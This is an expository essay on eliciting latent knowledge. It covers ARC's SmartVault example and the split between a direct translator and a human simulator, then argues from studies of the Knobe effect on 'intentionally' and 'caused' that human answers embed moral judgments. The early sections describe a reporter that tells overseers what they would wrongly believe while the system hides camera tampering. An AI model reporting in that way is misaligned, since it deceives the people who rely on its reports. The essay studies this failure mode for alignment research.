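# Eliciting latent knowledge when human answers to factual questions embed value judgments

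## How training on human answers could carry values into factual reports

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including things that the people training it cannot check. The knowledge is latent because it is part of the system's internal state and affects what the system does without appearing in its ordinary output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and later work uses its example and much of its vocabulary.

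The obvious way to elicit a system's latent knowledge is to train it on answers that people endorse. The best-known weakness of this plan is that people answer wrongly when something hides the truth from them. A second weakness would remain even if people could see everything. Whether somebody caused an accident, or intended it, sounds like a question of fact, but people's answers may depend partly on whether they think the person did wrong. A system that learned to match such answers would present moral judgments to its users as facts. Could it instead report what happened, and separately state the standard by which people judge it?

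### The SmartVault

ARC's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many sensors and actuators, which a person could not operate well by hand, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose forecast has the highest predicted rating.

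The ratings depend only on the video, so a forecast can look perfect even when the actions put a convincing fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond that is gone. But a predictor that correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond produced by tampering must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it would have got the picture wrong. Christiano and colleagues mean roughly this when they write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They don't formally define knowledge, and argue that the cases they care about are clear enough without a definition.

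They therefore add a second output, the reporter, to the model. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To train it, they imagine letting a weak AI run the vault. Its attempts at tampering are so clumsy that people can tell exactly what happened from the video and the actions, and can label each scene with confidence. They hope that a reporter that learns to answer correctly about these easy scenes will also answer correctly about scenes that nobody can follow.

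### Two reporters with the same training score

To show how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human labellers both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend directly only on the variables whose arrows point into it. Together, these probabilities determine how likely every combination of values is, so anyone who observes some of the variables can work out probabilities for the rest. Real neural networks and people are messier than this, but the authors defend the picture as a test case because a training method that ought to work in general should also work here.

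The two nets contain different variables. The predictor's net might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is at that point. The human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". In this case, it is easy to set the human variable from the predictor's variables by searching the points for the diamond and finding which human value covers that point. The direct translator is a reporter that fills in the human variables this way and answers from the result.

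The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two reporters in two worlds with identical video. In the first, the diamond is safe. In the second, a thief has it and the camera feed is fake. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "Yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "Yes" in the first and "No" in the second.

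This difference doesn't show during training. People can tell what happened in the easy scenes, so what a person would conclude is also true, and the two reporters give the same answer to every question. They therefore get the same loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce, and the labels don't favour either one. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them while the direct translator is penalised for being right.

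ARC invited proposals for training methods that would avoid this problem. It received 197, gave prizes to 32, and published counterexamples to the main families of proposals. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved two theorems about the problem. The first shows that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system capable enough to score as well as possible under any change of conditions is a simulator of the evaluator. The second shows that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some outside it, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may still produce the simulator. The second theorem establishes that this risk exists, but not how large it is.

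Christiano had already put the contrast into symbols in a post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let ω stand for the observations, s for a state of the world in human terms and s′ for a state in the AI's own terms. P is what the human believes, P′ is what the AI system's model implies, and c is the map from AI terms to human ones. "Answer" is a function that takes a question q and a set of beliefs in human terms, and returns a reply in ordinary language. Slightly simplified, the two policies are:

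HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

The second line needs the map c, which may be very complicated. The first doesn't, so training might find the first more easily. For a question about values, the important part is what the two lines share. Both end by applying the same function, Answer, to a picture of the world in human terms. The direct translator and the human simulator differ in where that picture comes from. If moral judgment enters when the picture is put into words, or is already part of the human variables that make up the picture, then the direct translator's answers will include it too.

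### A guard, a door and a rule

Suppose a guard leaves a vault door open, and ten minutes later a thief walks in through it and takes the diamond. Did the guard cause the theft?

The descriptive facts of the case, d, are that the guard left at two o'clock, the door stood open, the thief came through it at ten past, and the thief would have failed if the door had been shut. Two versions of the case share these facts and differ only in the guard's instructions. In the first, the guard is told to shut the door on leaving, and in the second, to leave it open for the cleaners. We assume, purely for illustration, that people answer "yes" to the first version and "no" to the second.

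A human answer can then be written as a function, h(d, v), where v is a normative judgment: here, whether the guard did something forbidden. The two versions have the same d and a different v, and h comes out differently. (That the instructions exist is of course a fact too, and a reporter could state it as one. The notation puts the standard on the side of v because the descriptive component of an answer is, by definition, the part that stays the same when only the norms change.)

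Such a shift can be interpreted in two ways. One is that "cause" is a purely descriptive word and people's disapproval has influenced how they use it. Then there is one correct answer for any given d, and since people gave two, at least one is wrong. The other is that "cause", as people ordinarily use the word, partly concerns what somebody was supposed to do. Then both answers may be correct, and any reporter whose answers depended on d alone would get one version of the story wrong, because it would have to give the same answer for both.

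The consequences for ELK depend on whether the shift is an error or part of the meaning. If it is an error, a reporter that accurately imitates people will copy it. A direct translator, which is supposed to fill in the human variables with what people *should* believe, would leave v out and be penalized in training each time. If the shift is part of the meaning, a faithful translator has to include v, so it must work out what the guard was supposed to do before it can answer a question about causes. The predictor may not have done this work already, because a model built to forecast video needs rules only where they help it predict what guards and thieves will do.

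Psychologists and philosophers argued over these readings well before anyone applied them to AI. In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* (2010), Knobe distinguished two views. On the first, usually called the bias account, people's basic competence is non-moral, but something else interferes, so that moral considerations distort a purely descriptive concept. On the second, usually called the competence account, moral considerations are part of the competence itself. Knobe argued for the competence account.

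One published reply, *Putting normativity in its proper place* (2010), objected that this pair of options conflates two levels of explanation, the problem that people's thinking solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. Separating the levels allows a third option, the "rational scientist". The vault example suggests how someone could respond to norms while still reasoning about facts. On hearing that the guard ignored a standing order, a listener may suspect that the guard was working with the thief. If that belief about what happened changes the listener's answer, the rule has served as evidence, and d differed between the two stories. "Holding d fixed" therefore has to mean holding fixed all of the listener's descriptive beliefs, including those about what the guard knew and wanted. Changing only the wording of a rule in an experiment does not necessarily achieve this.

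### Why more answers do not settle it

Human answers alone cannot show which reading is right, no matter how many there are. Any pattern of answers h(d, v) fits two explanations equally well: a descriptive concept plus a distortion that depends on v, or a concept that includes v, with no distortion.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a similar result about preferences. Observed behaviour does not determine how to separate a person's goals from their flawed way of pursuing them, even with a preference for simple explanations. Separating them requires normative assumptions from outside the data. The theorem does not cover the meanings of words, so the parallel is an analogy, but it suggests looking for another kind of evidence, such as whether people take an answer back once they notice what influenced it.

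These errors also differ from the ones ELK researchers usually worry about. In the SmartVault example, people answer wrongly because the camera misleads them, and another camera might correct them. In the guard example, they know everything about the door, the time and the thief, but their answer still changes with the rule. This is a problem for the standard definition of the target, the endorsed answer, which is the answer trainers would accept as correct if they understood the situation. Trainers can understand the situation completely and still accept an answer that depends on v.

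Such a shift would also not average out as noise. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point out that models can sometimes correct scattered errors in their feedback but have an incentive to fit systematic ones. They try attaching a description of the evaluator's slant to each training example. Disapproval that reliably pushes answers one way is systematic, and if it is an error, it looks like the kind of learnable mistake that the first theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers. Their framework does not settle whether it is an error, because it assumes that each question refers unambiguously to a variable that developers and the AI system share. People who disagree about "cause" disagree about which variable the word refers to, one that depends on d or one that depends on both d and v. The framework's definition of an honest answer cannot be applied until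 someone chooses between these variables.

Christiano and colleagues suggest ways to handle imperfect labels. Trainers could penalise an answer only when they are confident that it is wrong. They could also train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, and recheck or discard the few examples that have a surprisingly large effect on the reporter. These measures suit rare mistakes that people correct once they notice them. In other cases, the critic might point out that a trainer would have answered "no" if the guard's instructions had been different. One trainer might then change the label, while another might keep it because she thinks the instructions are part of what it is to cause a theft. The critic has worked as intended in both cases, but the labels now depend on how each trainer understands the word "cause".

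A training set can also hide the dependence completely. Suppose that in every labelled scene the guard's orders are to shut the door. Then v never varies, and a reporter that treats the rule as fixed fits the labels as well as one that checks the rule each time. Their answers differ only when they are used in a vault where the guard has different orders. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Value laden* describes a broader version of this hazard. It defines a category as value-laden if people use information about what ought to be when deciding what belongs in it, whether or not they notice. One of its examples is "poison", since people who agree on everything vodka does to the body may still disagree about whether it is a poison. When people apply such a category to a new case, their classification can depend on considerations that played no part in the training examples. The entry mainly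 discusses the risk that an AI system will fail to learn the human boundary. For a reporter, learning the boundary perfectly is also a concern, because it means learning the values that determine the boundary.

Christiano and colleagues at ARC deliberately limit themselves to what they call narrow ELK, which covers straightforward questions with unambiguous answers, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" "Did the guard cause the theft?" sounds like the same sort of question. Whether it is depends on whether value judgments bias people's answers about causes or are part of what "cause" means.

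### Three possible reports

What should a reporter say about the guard? There are at least three candidates.

The model could give the endorsed answer: "Yes, the guard caused the theft." This answer is short, uses the question's wording, and is what training on human answers aims to produce. But it also commits the user to whatever standard the trainers had in mind, without stating it. A user who thinks the order to shut the door was stupid has no way to remove that standard from the answer.

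A second reporter gives only d, saying that the guard left at two, the door was open, the thief used it at ten past, and a shut door would have stopped the thief. None of these statements has to involve anyone's values. But they don't answer the user's question about causes, and if the ordinary word includes a norm, more detail about the door won't answer it either. Values can also affect which facts the reporter mentions. The list leaves out the colour of the door and the thief's shoes, presumably because they don't matter. *Value laden* makes this point about side effects. If a cancer drug raises one hormone by 5%, that may not be worth reporting, but a patient would want to hear about a 5% rise in serotonin that alters their moods. An AI system can't tell from data about blood chemistry which change is important.

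The third candidate is an itemised report, which gives the descriptive findings and, separately, the standard applied to them. For the vault, it might read: "The guard left the door open, and the thief came in through it. The guard's instructions were to shut it. By that standard, leaving it open was a violation, and people who apply the standard would say that the guard caused the theft." A user who holds the bias account can stop after the first sentence, while one who holds the competence account has both inputs needed to apply the word "caused", the findings and the standard, and can try another standard to see whether the answer changes.

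An itemised report, which states the descriptive part (d) and the value judgment (v) separately, assumes that the two can be separated. Some philosophers deny this for some words. Such a report also needs training labels that separate d from v, but a human labeller's bare "yes" combines them. What training would reward when labels depend on norms is a separate problem.

### Stating a rule without endorsing it

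An itemised report does more than move the difficulty, because a reporter can work out the normative judgment v by representing a norm without endorsing it. Someone who thinks a rule is absurd can still truthfully say "This broke the rule", since that only describes how the action relates to the rule. Someone who says "This was wrong" ordinarily also endorses the norm.

Lawyers use the difference all the time. Carpentier, in *Legal Statements*, reduces statements of law to the form "legally, one ought to" do something, where "legally" shows whose "ought" it is. Speakers often leave that word out. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called normative statements "detached" when they are informative but the speaker does not express acceptance of the point of view behind them. When the speaker does express acceptance, the statement is "committed". McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, explains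 the distinction and offers a new analysis of it. Philosophers of law still disagree about how detached statements work and whether the notion is coherent.

An inspector who privately considers the order about the door pointless can still write, in a review of the theft, that the guard should have shut it. Colleagues will understand this as a report of what the orders required, but a member of the public who reads the same sentence in a newspaper may well hear blame. A reporter trained to produce such sentences could be stating a requirement or assigning blame, and readers couldn't tell which from the sentence alone. Naming the standard ("the site's instructions required the guard to shut the door") removes most of the doubt. "The guard caused the theft" is a harder case than the inspector's sentence, because it has no "should" to warn readers that the claim may depend on a standard.

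The difference between representing a norm and endorsing it shows when norms conflict. Suppose the vault's instructions require the guard to shut the door, and the fire regulations require it to stay open while anyone is inside. A reporter can represent both and state without contradiction that the guard followed one and broke the other, but it cannot endorse both as the final standard for what the guard should have done. If its training allows only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the guard caused the theft, and the answer depends on what the guard was supposed to do, then the answer has to follow one of the two standards, and the user will not learn which.

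## "Intentionally": the chairman who harms or helps the environment

The answers about the guard were assumed. For the word "intentionally", psychologists have collected answers from thousands of people in dozens of countries. These answers depend on whether what happens in a story is morally good or bad, even when the person in it seems to know, want and do the same things.

The stories are about side effects. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe counts an outcome as a side effect when the agent knows that an action will cause it but does not act for that purpose. A surgeon who repairs a knee, for example, knows that the cut will leave a scar but doesn't operate in order to leave one. The philosopher Alfred Mele argued in 2001 that nobody ever brings about a side effect intentionally, while Michael Bratman thought that people sometimes do. Knobe and the psychologist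 Bertram Malle had concluded in 1997 that ordinary people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to produce it.

### One changed word

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested that conclusion with two stories on 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one story, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. The other story is almost identical, except that the program helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care at all about helping it.

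Each person read one of the stories, chosen at random, and rated from 0 to 6 how much blame (or praise) the chairman deserved. They also said whether he had harmed (or helped) the environment intentionally. Of those who read the harm story, 82% said yes, compared with 23% of those who read the help story.

A second experiment, with 42 people, moved the story to a battlefield. A lieutenant sends a squad to the top of a hill, caring only about taking the hill. In one version, he knows that the order will put the soldiers in the line of fire, and 77% said that he did so intentionally. In the other, he knows that it will take them out of the line of fire, and 30% said so. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 points of blame for harm and 1.4 points of praise for help. Knobe suggested that this gap might explain why the answers about intention differed. He also warned that people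 may be wrong to call side effects intentional, since ordinary usage is not the final authority. Mele withdrew the claim that they are always wrong to do so.

### How well the result has held up

The side-effect effect is one of the more robust findings in psychology. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 published studies, running each with about half of 125 samples that included 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28, including the chairman study, produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the chairman study's replication an effect size of d = 1.75 (95% confidence interval 1.70 to 1.80), compared with 1.45 in the original. The statistic d measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and psychologists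 usually call 0.8 large. The entry also lists a second successful replication, from a project that retested experimental philosophy.

In the newest large test, *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), a random sample of 2,295 people from the German population each read one of the two stories. Of those who read about the harm, 90.5% called it intentional, while 7.5% of those who read about the help called it intentional, a wider gap than in almost any earlier study.

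The gap also varied between groups. In their statistical model, it is narrowest for men who are first-generation immigrants, belong to a religious community and have young children, at 71% for harm and 43% for help. It is widest for women managers who are native to Germany and have no religious affiliation, at 97% and 1%. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the results for these groups may not replicate. If they do, a reporter's answers about intention would depend on who labelled its training data. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues infer that there is almost certainly no single true explanation of the effect. That seems to me too strong a conclusion to draw from two survey questions, because people who apply a word in the same way can still disagree about how bad it is to harm the environment.

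Knobe notes that four-year-olds also show the effect when they hear a simplified version of the story. The effect appears in Hindi as well. In *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, Knobe and Burra gave Hindi translations of the stories to 61 Hindi-speaking students at Princeton and Yale. The Hindi adverb *jaan-bujhkar* serves as "intentionally", though it comes from the verb for "to know". Of the students whose question contained it, 75% applied it to the harm and 14% to the help.

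A related finding did not replicate. In an earlier study, 44 people judged a director's action more intentional when it encouraged gay kissing than when it encouraged kissing in general, and the researchers took this as a sign of unspoken disapproval. Klein and colleagues tested 7,117 people and found no such difference, with average ratings of 3.48 and 3.51 out of 7. Developers should therefore be wary of using answers about intention to detect what their labellers secretly disapprove of. McGuire (2014) argues, more broadly, that the chairman effect itself is an artifact of hypothetical cases. If so, labels for imagined scenes could teach a reporter to use "intentionally" in a way that people don't when they talk about real events.

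### "Intention" and "intentionally"

Changing the question has almost as large an effect as changing the story. In an experiment that Knobe and Burra describe, some people answered whether the chairman acted "intentionally" and others whether it was his "intention" to harm or help the environment:

| Share answering "yes" | "Intentionally" | "Intention" |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 87% | 29% |
| Help | 20% | 0% |

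The answers moved further apart when the philosopher Hugh McCann put both questions on the same questionnaire, where people might have noticed a contradiction. In that study, 80% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and only 12% said that it was his intention to do so.

Knobe and Burra conclude that people use "intention" to describe an agent's mental state, while their use of "intentionally" also depends on whether the behaviour is good or bad. People use "intentionally" much as they use "intention" when a side effect is good, but more as they use "foresaw" when it is bad. The Hindi answers fit this pattern, since 80% of those asked about the chairman's knowledge said that he knew about the harm, and 90% that he knew about the help.

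The separation isn't perfect, given the gap between 29% and 0%. Knobe also reports that people mostly reject both "he intended to harm" and "he intended to help", but reject the second more firmly. Still, a developer who wants to know about the chairman's purpose would get labels with much less moral judgment in them by asking about his intention.

### Does blame distort the answers?

Readers' dislike of the chairman may explain their answers. In a commentary printed with Knobe's 2010 article, Mark Alicke and David Rose argue that people who react badly to someone interpret evidence about intention in whatever way justifies blame. They suggest that readers see the chairman who harms the environment as "a major jerk" and the one who helps it as only a minor one. Thomas Nadelhoffer similarly proposed that negative emotion stops people from applying the concept of intentional action correctly.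 On this account, the right answer is that the chairman neither harmed nor helped the environment intentionally.

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman gave a different explanation, based on the rules of conversation. Saying "he didn't do it intentionally" usually suggests that he is not to blame. People who don't want to suggest this may answer "yes" even if their concept of intentional action doesn't cover the case.

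Knobe reviews several experiments that count against these explanations. Liane Young and colleagues gave the stories to patients with damage to a brain area important for emotional responses. The patients showed the usual pattern, and all of them called the harm intentional. Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski let people say that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally but was responsible for the harm. People could then deny intention without suggesting that he was innocent, but they chose "intentionally" as often as before. Steve Guglielmo and Malle found that people generally judge intention faster than blame, and that a statistical model in which judgments of intention influence judgments of blame fits the answers better than one in which blame influences intention.

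Together these results make it unlikely that blame itself produces the effect, but they are weaker evidence against a broader version of the bias account. A reader could judge that harming the environment is bad well before deciding whether to blame anyone, and that judgment could still distort the answer about intention. Alicke and Rose include such judgments in what they call "evaluative reactions".

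Knobe accepts that a judgment of this kind comes first, but treats it as part of the competence. He pictures attitudes on a scale from strongly against an outcome to strongly for it. People compare the agent's attitude with a default, the attitude they would expect someone to have, and apply words such as "in favor" when the agent's attitude is far enough beyond it. He compares this to a teacher who sets a default score of 75% on an easy test and 65% on a hard one, and gives an A for any score 20 points above the default.

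People expect a mildly positive attitude towards helping the environment, so an indifferent chairman falls short of the default. They expect a mildly negative attitude towards harming it, so the same indifference is well to the positive side of the default. Knobe develops this account for "in favor" and proposes the same general approach for "intentionally". The model also explains why people are less willing to call a harm intentional when the agent deeply regrets it, since regret makes the agent's attitude more negative.

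### Costs, and reasons that the chairman ignored

People may judge the harm intentional and the help unintentional for reasons that don't involve morality. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, proposes the trade-off hypothesis, which holds that people think of costs as incurred intentionally to get a benefit. Harming the environment is a cost of the chairman's profits, while helping it is just an added benefit.

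To test this, Machery wrote two stories about Joe, who wants the largest smoothie in the shop. In one, the cashier tells him that it comes in a commemorative cup, and he doesn't care about the cup. In the other, the smoothie costs a dollar more than it used to, and he doesn't care about the dollar. Among 126 students, 95% of those who read about the dollar said Joe paid it intentionally, but only 45% of those who read about the cup said he obtained it intentionally. Most students rated both actions as morally neutral.

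This shows that a gap can appear without blame or praise. But Joe hands over the extra dollar in order to get the drink, so it is a means and not a side effect, and people might call any means intentional. Machery's definition of a cost includes means. Regret is also a problem for the hypothesis, because the harm is a cost whether or not the executive regrets it. In *Normativity in Action*, Hindriks cites an experiment by Guglielmo and Malle in which 87% of people called the harm intentional when the executive was indifferent, but only 40% did when he thought it unfortunate.

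Hindriks explains the drop by whether the chairman ignores a normative reason, which is a consideration that counts for or against an action whether or not it motivates anyone. On Hindriks's account, people bring about an effect intentionally if they expect it, believe that it counts against what they are doing, don't care about it and go ahead anyway. The indifferent chairman meets these conditions when he harms the environment, but a regretful one doesn't, because he gives the harm some weight. Ignoring a reason *in favour* of an action doesn't make the effect intentional, so the chairman who helps the environment does not do so intentionally.

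Hindriks's main objection to Knobe is that acting intentionally should depend on the agent's frame of mind, not on the morals of whoever is judging. One of Knobe's own experiments supports this. A chairman in Nazi Germany makes changes to his company without caring that they will violate a racial identification law or, in another version, comply with it. The regime used the law to send people to concentration camps. Readers today think violating this law was good, so if their own morals set the standard, they should be reluctant to say he violated it intentionally. But 81% said he violated it intentionally, and only 30% said he complied with it intentionally.

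People can therefore apply a norm they find abhorrent when they answer. Their own values may still matter, since Knobe cites a study in which people with different moral views about harming the environment gave different answers about the same chairman. Hindriks could reply that these people also made different assumptions about what the chairman realised, because the story leaves open whether he saw the harm as a reason against the program.

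### A missing answer

Guglielmo and Malle also object that asking people whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", yes or no, gives them no way to say that he harmed it *knowingly*. When Guglielmo and Malle let people choose among several descriptions of what he did, few chose "intentionally", even in the harm case.

The effect remains when people rate their agreement on a seven-point scale. Knobe reports that they moderately agree that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and moderately disagree that he helped it intentionally. But participants using the scale still couldn't answer "knowingly". Nichols and Ulatowski didn't offer that answer either; their extra option was about responsibility. Comparing the studies suggests that many people who answer "yes" want to say that the chairman knew what would happen, and will use a better word for this if they have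 one.

The objection is limited too, because people can choose "knowingly" as the best description without thinking that "intentionally" is false. A trainer could find out whether they do by asking about each word separately, which would also produce more useful labels than a single "yes" or "no".

### Where a competence ends

Even if psychologists agreed on every step between reading the story and answering, they might still disagree about whether "yes" is a mistake. In another commentary on Knobe's article, Joshua Alexander, Ron Mallon and Jonathan Weinberg point out that he never explains what makes something part of a competence. He treats the desire to blame and the rules of conversation as outside interference, but treats the choice of which alternatives to compare with reality as part of the competence. Linguists would usually count that choice as a matter of attention, not as part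 of a word's meaning. Deciding what belongs to the competence requires an account of what judgments about intention are for, and each side assumes a different one.

Machery reaches a similar conclusion from theories of concepts. In Ned Block's theory, every inference that someone makes with a concept is part of having it, so even an effect caused by conversational rules would be part of competence with the concept. In Jerry Fodor's theory, no inference is part of having a concept, so even an effect with no outside cause would not be part of that competence. Christopher Peacocke's theory includes some inferences and excludes others, but philosophers haven't agreed which ones count for "intentional". More experiments would show which process produces the answers, but not which theory to use.

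As with "cause", a direct translator can't give a settled answer until developers choose a definition of "intentionally", and they should tell users which one they chose.

### What the reporter should answer

Each explanation recommends an answer, if we assume that people use the word correctly except where the explanation identifies a mistake:

| Explanation | Harmed intentionally? | Helped intentionally? | What the reporter must work out |
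|---|---|---|---|
| Competence account (Knobe) | Yes | No | How his attitude compares with the expected one |
| Bias from blame | No | No | What he was trying to do |
| Trade-off (Machery) | Yes | No | Whether he accepted the effect as a cost |
| Normative reasons (Hindriks) | Yes | No | Whether he ignored what he saw as a reason against it |
| Missing answer (Guglielmo and Malle) | No, but knowingly | No, but knowingly | What he foresaw and what he wanted |

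Three of the explanations give the same pair of answers, so a reporter could not learn which one to follow from labels for stories like the original two. Which one it followed would affect its answers about other stories. If the chairman regretted the harm, a reporter that looked for costs would still answer "yes", while one that looked for ignored reasons would answer "no". In the racial law case, a reporter that used its trainers' morals would disagree with most people about both versions.

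Hindriks's account is the most convenient for ELK. Whether the chairman believed that the harm counted against the program is a fact about his mind. A predictor might represent that fact, and a reporter can state it without making a value judgment about the environment. The account still involves a norm, but as something the chairman believed. On Knobe's account, the reporter also needs information about the attitude people *expect* of a chairman, which facts about this particular chairman can't provide.

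### The chairman, itemised

An itemised report can avoid choosing between these accounts. For the harm story, it might read: "The vice-president told the chairman that the program would harm the environment. The chairman approved it to increase profits, and harming the environment was not his goal. He said he did not care about the harm. Many people think environmental harm counts against a plan, and by that standard he ignored a reason to stop. In a German survey about a similar case, nine people in ten said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally."

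Four separate sentences state what the chairman foresaw, what he aimed at, what he cared about, and the norm. For the help story, the first three change only from "harm" to "help", but the norm now counts in favour of the plan. The survey result is a fact about how people talk, so someone who holds the bias account can accept it and still think that the nine people were wrong.

The itemised version loses nothing on the bias account, but on the competence account it leaves out a step, because knowing the chairman's attitude and the relevant norm doesn't tell a user how far beyond the default an attitude must be for the act to count as intentional. The survey result partly fills this gap, but only for cases close to the one surveyed. The omission matters most when a rule contains the word "intentionally". If an insurance policy excludes damage that the policyholder causes intentionally, an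 itemised report leaves someone else to decide whether the chairman's company gets paid.

The wording of the items also needs care, because other words shift in the same way as "intentionally". Knobe reports average agreement, on seven-point scales, of 4.6 that the chairman "decided" to harm the environment and 2.7 that he "decided" to help it. People also agree more readily that he harmed the environment "in order to" increase profits than that he helped it "in order to" do so. Even "knew" shows a similar effect in some experiments. A reporter that avoids "intentionally" could therefore express the same judgment with "decided". It is safer to state the warning the chairman received and his reply.

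The chairman's wishes are harder to report. Hindriks cites ratings of 3.4 for whether he desired to harm the environment and 1.6 for whether he desired to help it. Guglielmo and Malle think such differences explain the answers about intention, but Hindriks thinks the harm rating is too close to the middle of the scale to explain them. If Guglielmo and Malle are right, readers took the two stories to differ in their descriptive facts. That inference would be reasonable, because the chairman shows how little the harm matters to him when he ignores a warning about it, but reveals almost nothing about his wishes by going ahead after good news.

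Readers of a short story have to guess what the chairman wanted. A predictor that had modelled him well might contain that information, and its reporter could tell people that he would have been equally content with no effect on the environment. If their answers still differed between the harm and help cases, different guesses about his wishes could not explain the difference.

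## "Caused": the professor, the assistant and the missing pens

Readers of the chairman's story had to guess what he wanted. A story about causes can require much less guessing, because its author can describe every event that led to the outcome and make clear which ones it depended on. Even then, people's answers about who caused the outcome change with the rules the characters are supposed to follow.

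### Two people take a pen

In *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008), Knobe and Fraser tested this with a story about a philosophy department. The receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members are supposed to buy their own, and the receptionist has emailed them several reminders. In practice, both groups take pens. One Monday morning, an assistant and a Professor Smith meet at the desk, and each takes a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

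People agreed much more that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did. Knobe and Fraser concluded that moral judgments play a direct part in producing causal judgments.

A later experiment changed only the rule, so that both groups could take pens. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe recount in *Normality and actual causal strength* (2017) that people who read this version were less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. Professors take pens equally often in both versions, so how often they take them can't explain the difference.

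### A driver with something to hide

Sixteen years before the pen experiment, Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, varied a person's motive and kept the rules the same. In the first of four studies, 174 psychology students read about John, who was driving at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone when he hit another car and injured its driver. Half read that John was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and the other half read that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. Every story included one other contributing factor: oil on the road, a branch covering a stop sign, or another driver who ran a stop sign.

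The students completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was". Of the 87 who read about the present, 43 named John, compared with 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine. When the other driver had run a stop sign, 8 of the 29 who read about the present named John, compared with 17 of the 29 who read about the cocaine, so John's motive changed which driver most of them picked.

The students then rated, from 0 to 10, how far John was the cause. The averages were much closer, 5.70 for the present and 6.50 for the cocaine. A small change in how people weigh the causes can therefore produce a large change in which one they name. A developer who asks labellers for *the* cause will collect more moral judgment than one who asks them to rate each cause.

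Alicke thought that people who want to blame someone exaggerate what that person caused, which is a version of the bias account. The philosopher Justin Sytsma later repeated the experiment and found that readers also think the man with the cocaine is a worse driver. If that belief explains the difference, readers of the two stories were judging different descriptive facts.

### The same place in the causal model

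The pen story is harder to explain in this way, and writing it as a structural causal model makes this clear. Such a model consists of variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of the variables that directly influence it. A drawing of the model looks like the Bayes nets in the SmartVault example, but its arrows stand for causal influence, so we can also use the model to work out what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable.

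Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Suppose a light comes on whenever the vault door is open. Someone who sees that the light is off can infer that the door is shut, but someone who turned it off by unscrewing the bulb learns nothing about the door. To represent unscrewing the bulb, we delete the equation for the light, set the light to "off" and leave the other equations unchanged.

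The pen story needs three variables, each with the value 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". "Professor" and "Assistant" record whether each person takes a pen, and "Shortage" records whether the receptionist has run out. The equation is:

Shortage = min(Professor, Assistant)

The shortage happens only if both people take a pen. In the story, all three variables are 1. If we intervene to set either Professor or Assistant to 0 and keep the other at 1, the shortage disappears. Each act was therefore necessary but not enough alone, and swapping the two names doesn't change the equation.

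Calculations with this equation give the same result for the professor and the assistant, so something else must lead people to pick the professor.

### Which alternatives come to mind

Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe proposed in 2009 that what people call a cause also depends on which alternatives they think are worth considering. To decide whether the professor caused the shortage, people imagine what would have happened if he had left the pens alone. They could do the same for the assistant, but they seldom do, because the assistant did nothing unusual. Norms make some alternatives seem more relevant than others, and people judge causes by the relevant ones. Hitchcock and Knobe thought this was useful because it directs attention to where someone could best step in to prevent the outcome next time.

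Icard and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. They suppose that people imagine many versions of an event and are more likely to imagine normal ones. An event is normal, in their sense, if it is both common and permitted. P(C) is how readily the candidate cause C comes to mind as happening, and P(A) is the same for the alternative cause, A. For each imagined version, people run one of two checks:

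1. If they imagine that C doesn't happen, they leave A as it was and check whether the outcome disappears. This tests whether C was *necessary*.
2. If they imagine that C does happen, they imagine A afresh, so that it may or may not happen, and check whether the outcome follows. This tests whether C was *sufficient* even if circumstances had been a little different.

The strength of C is the share of checks that come out positive. When the outcome requires both causes, the first check always succeeds, and the second succeeds as often as A happens. This gives:

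strength(C) = 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A)

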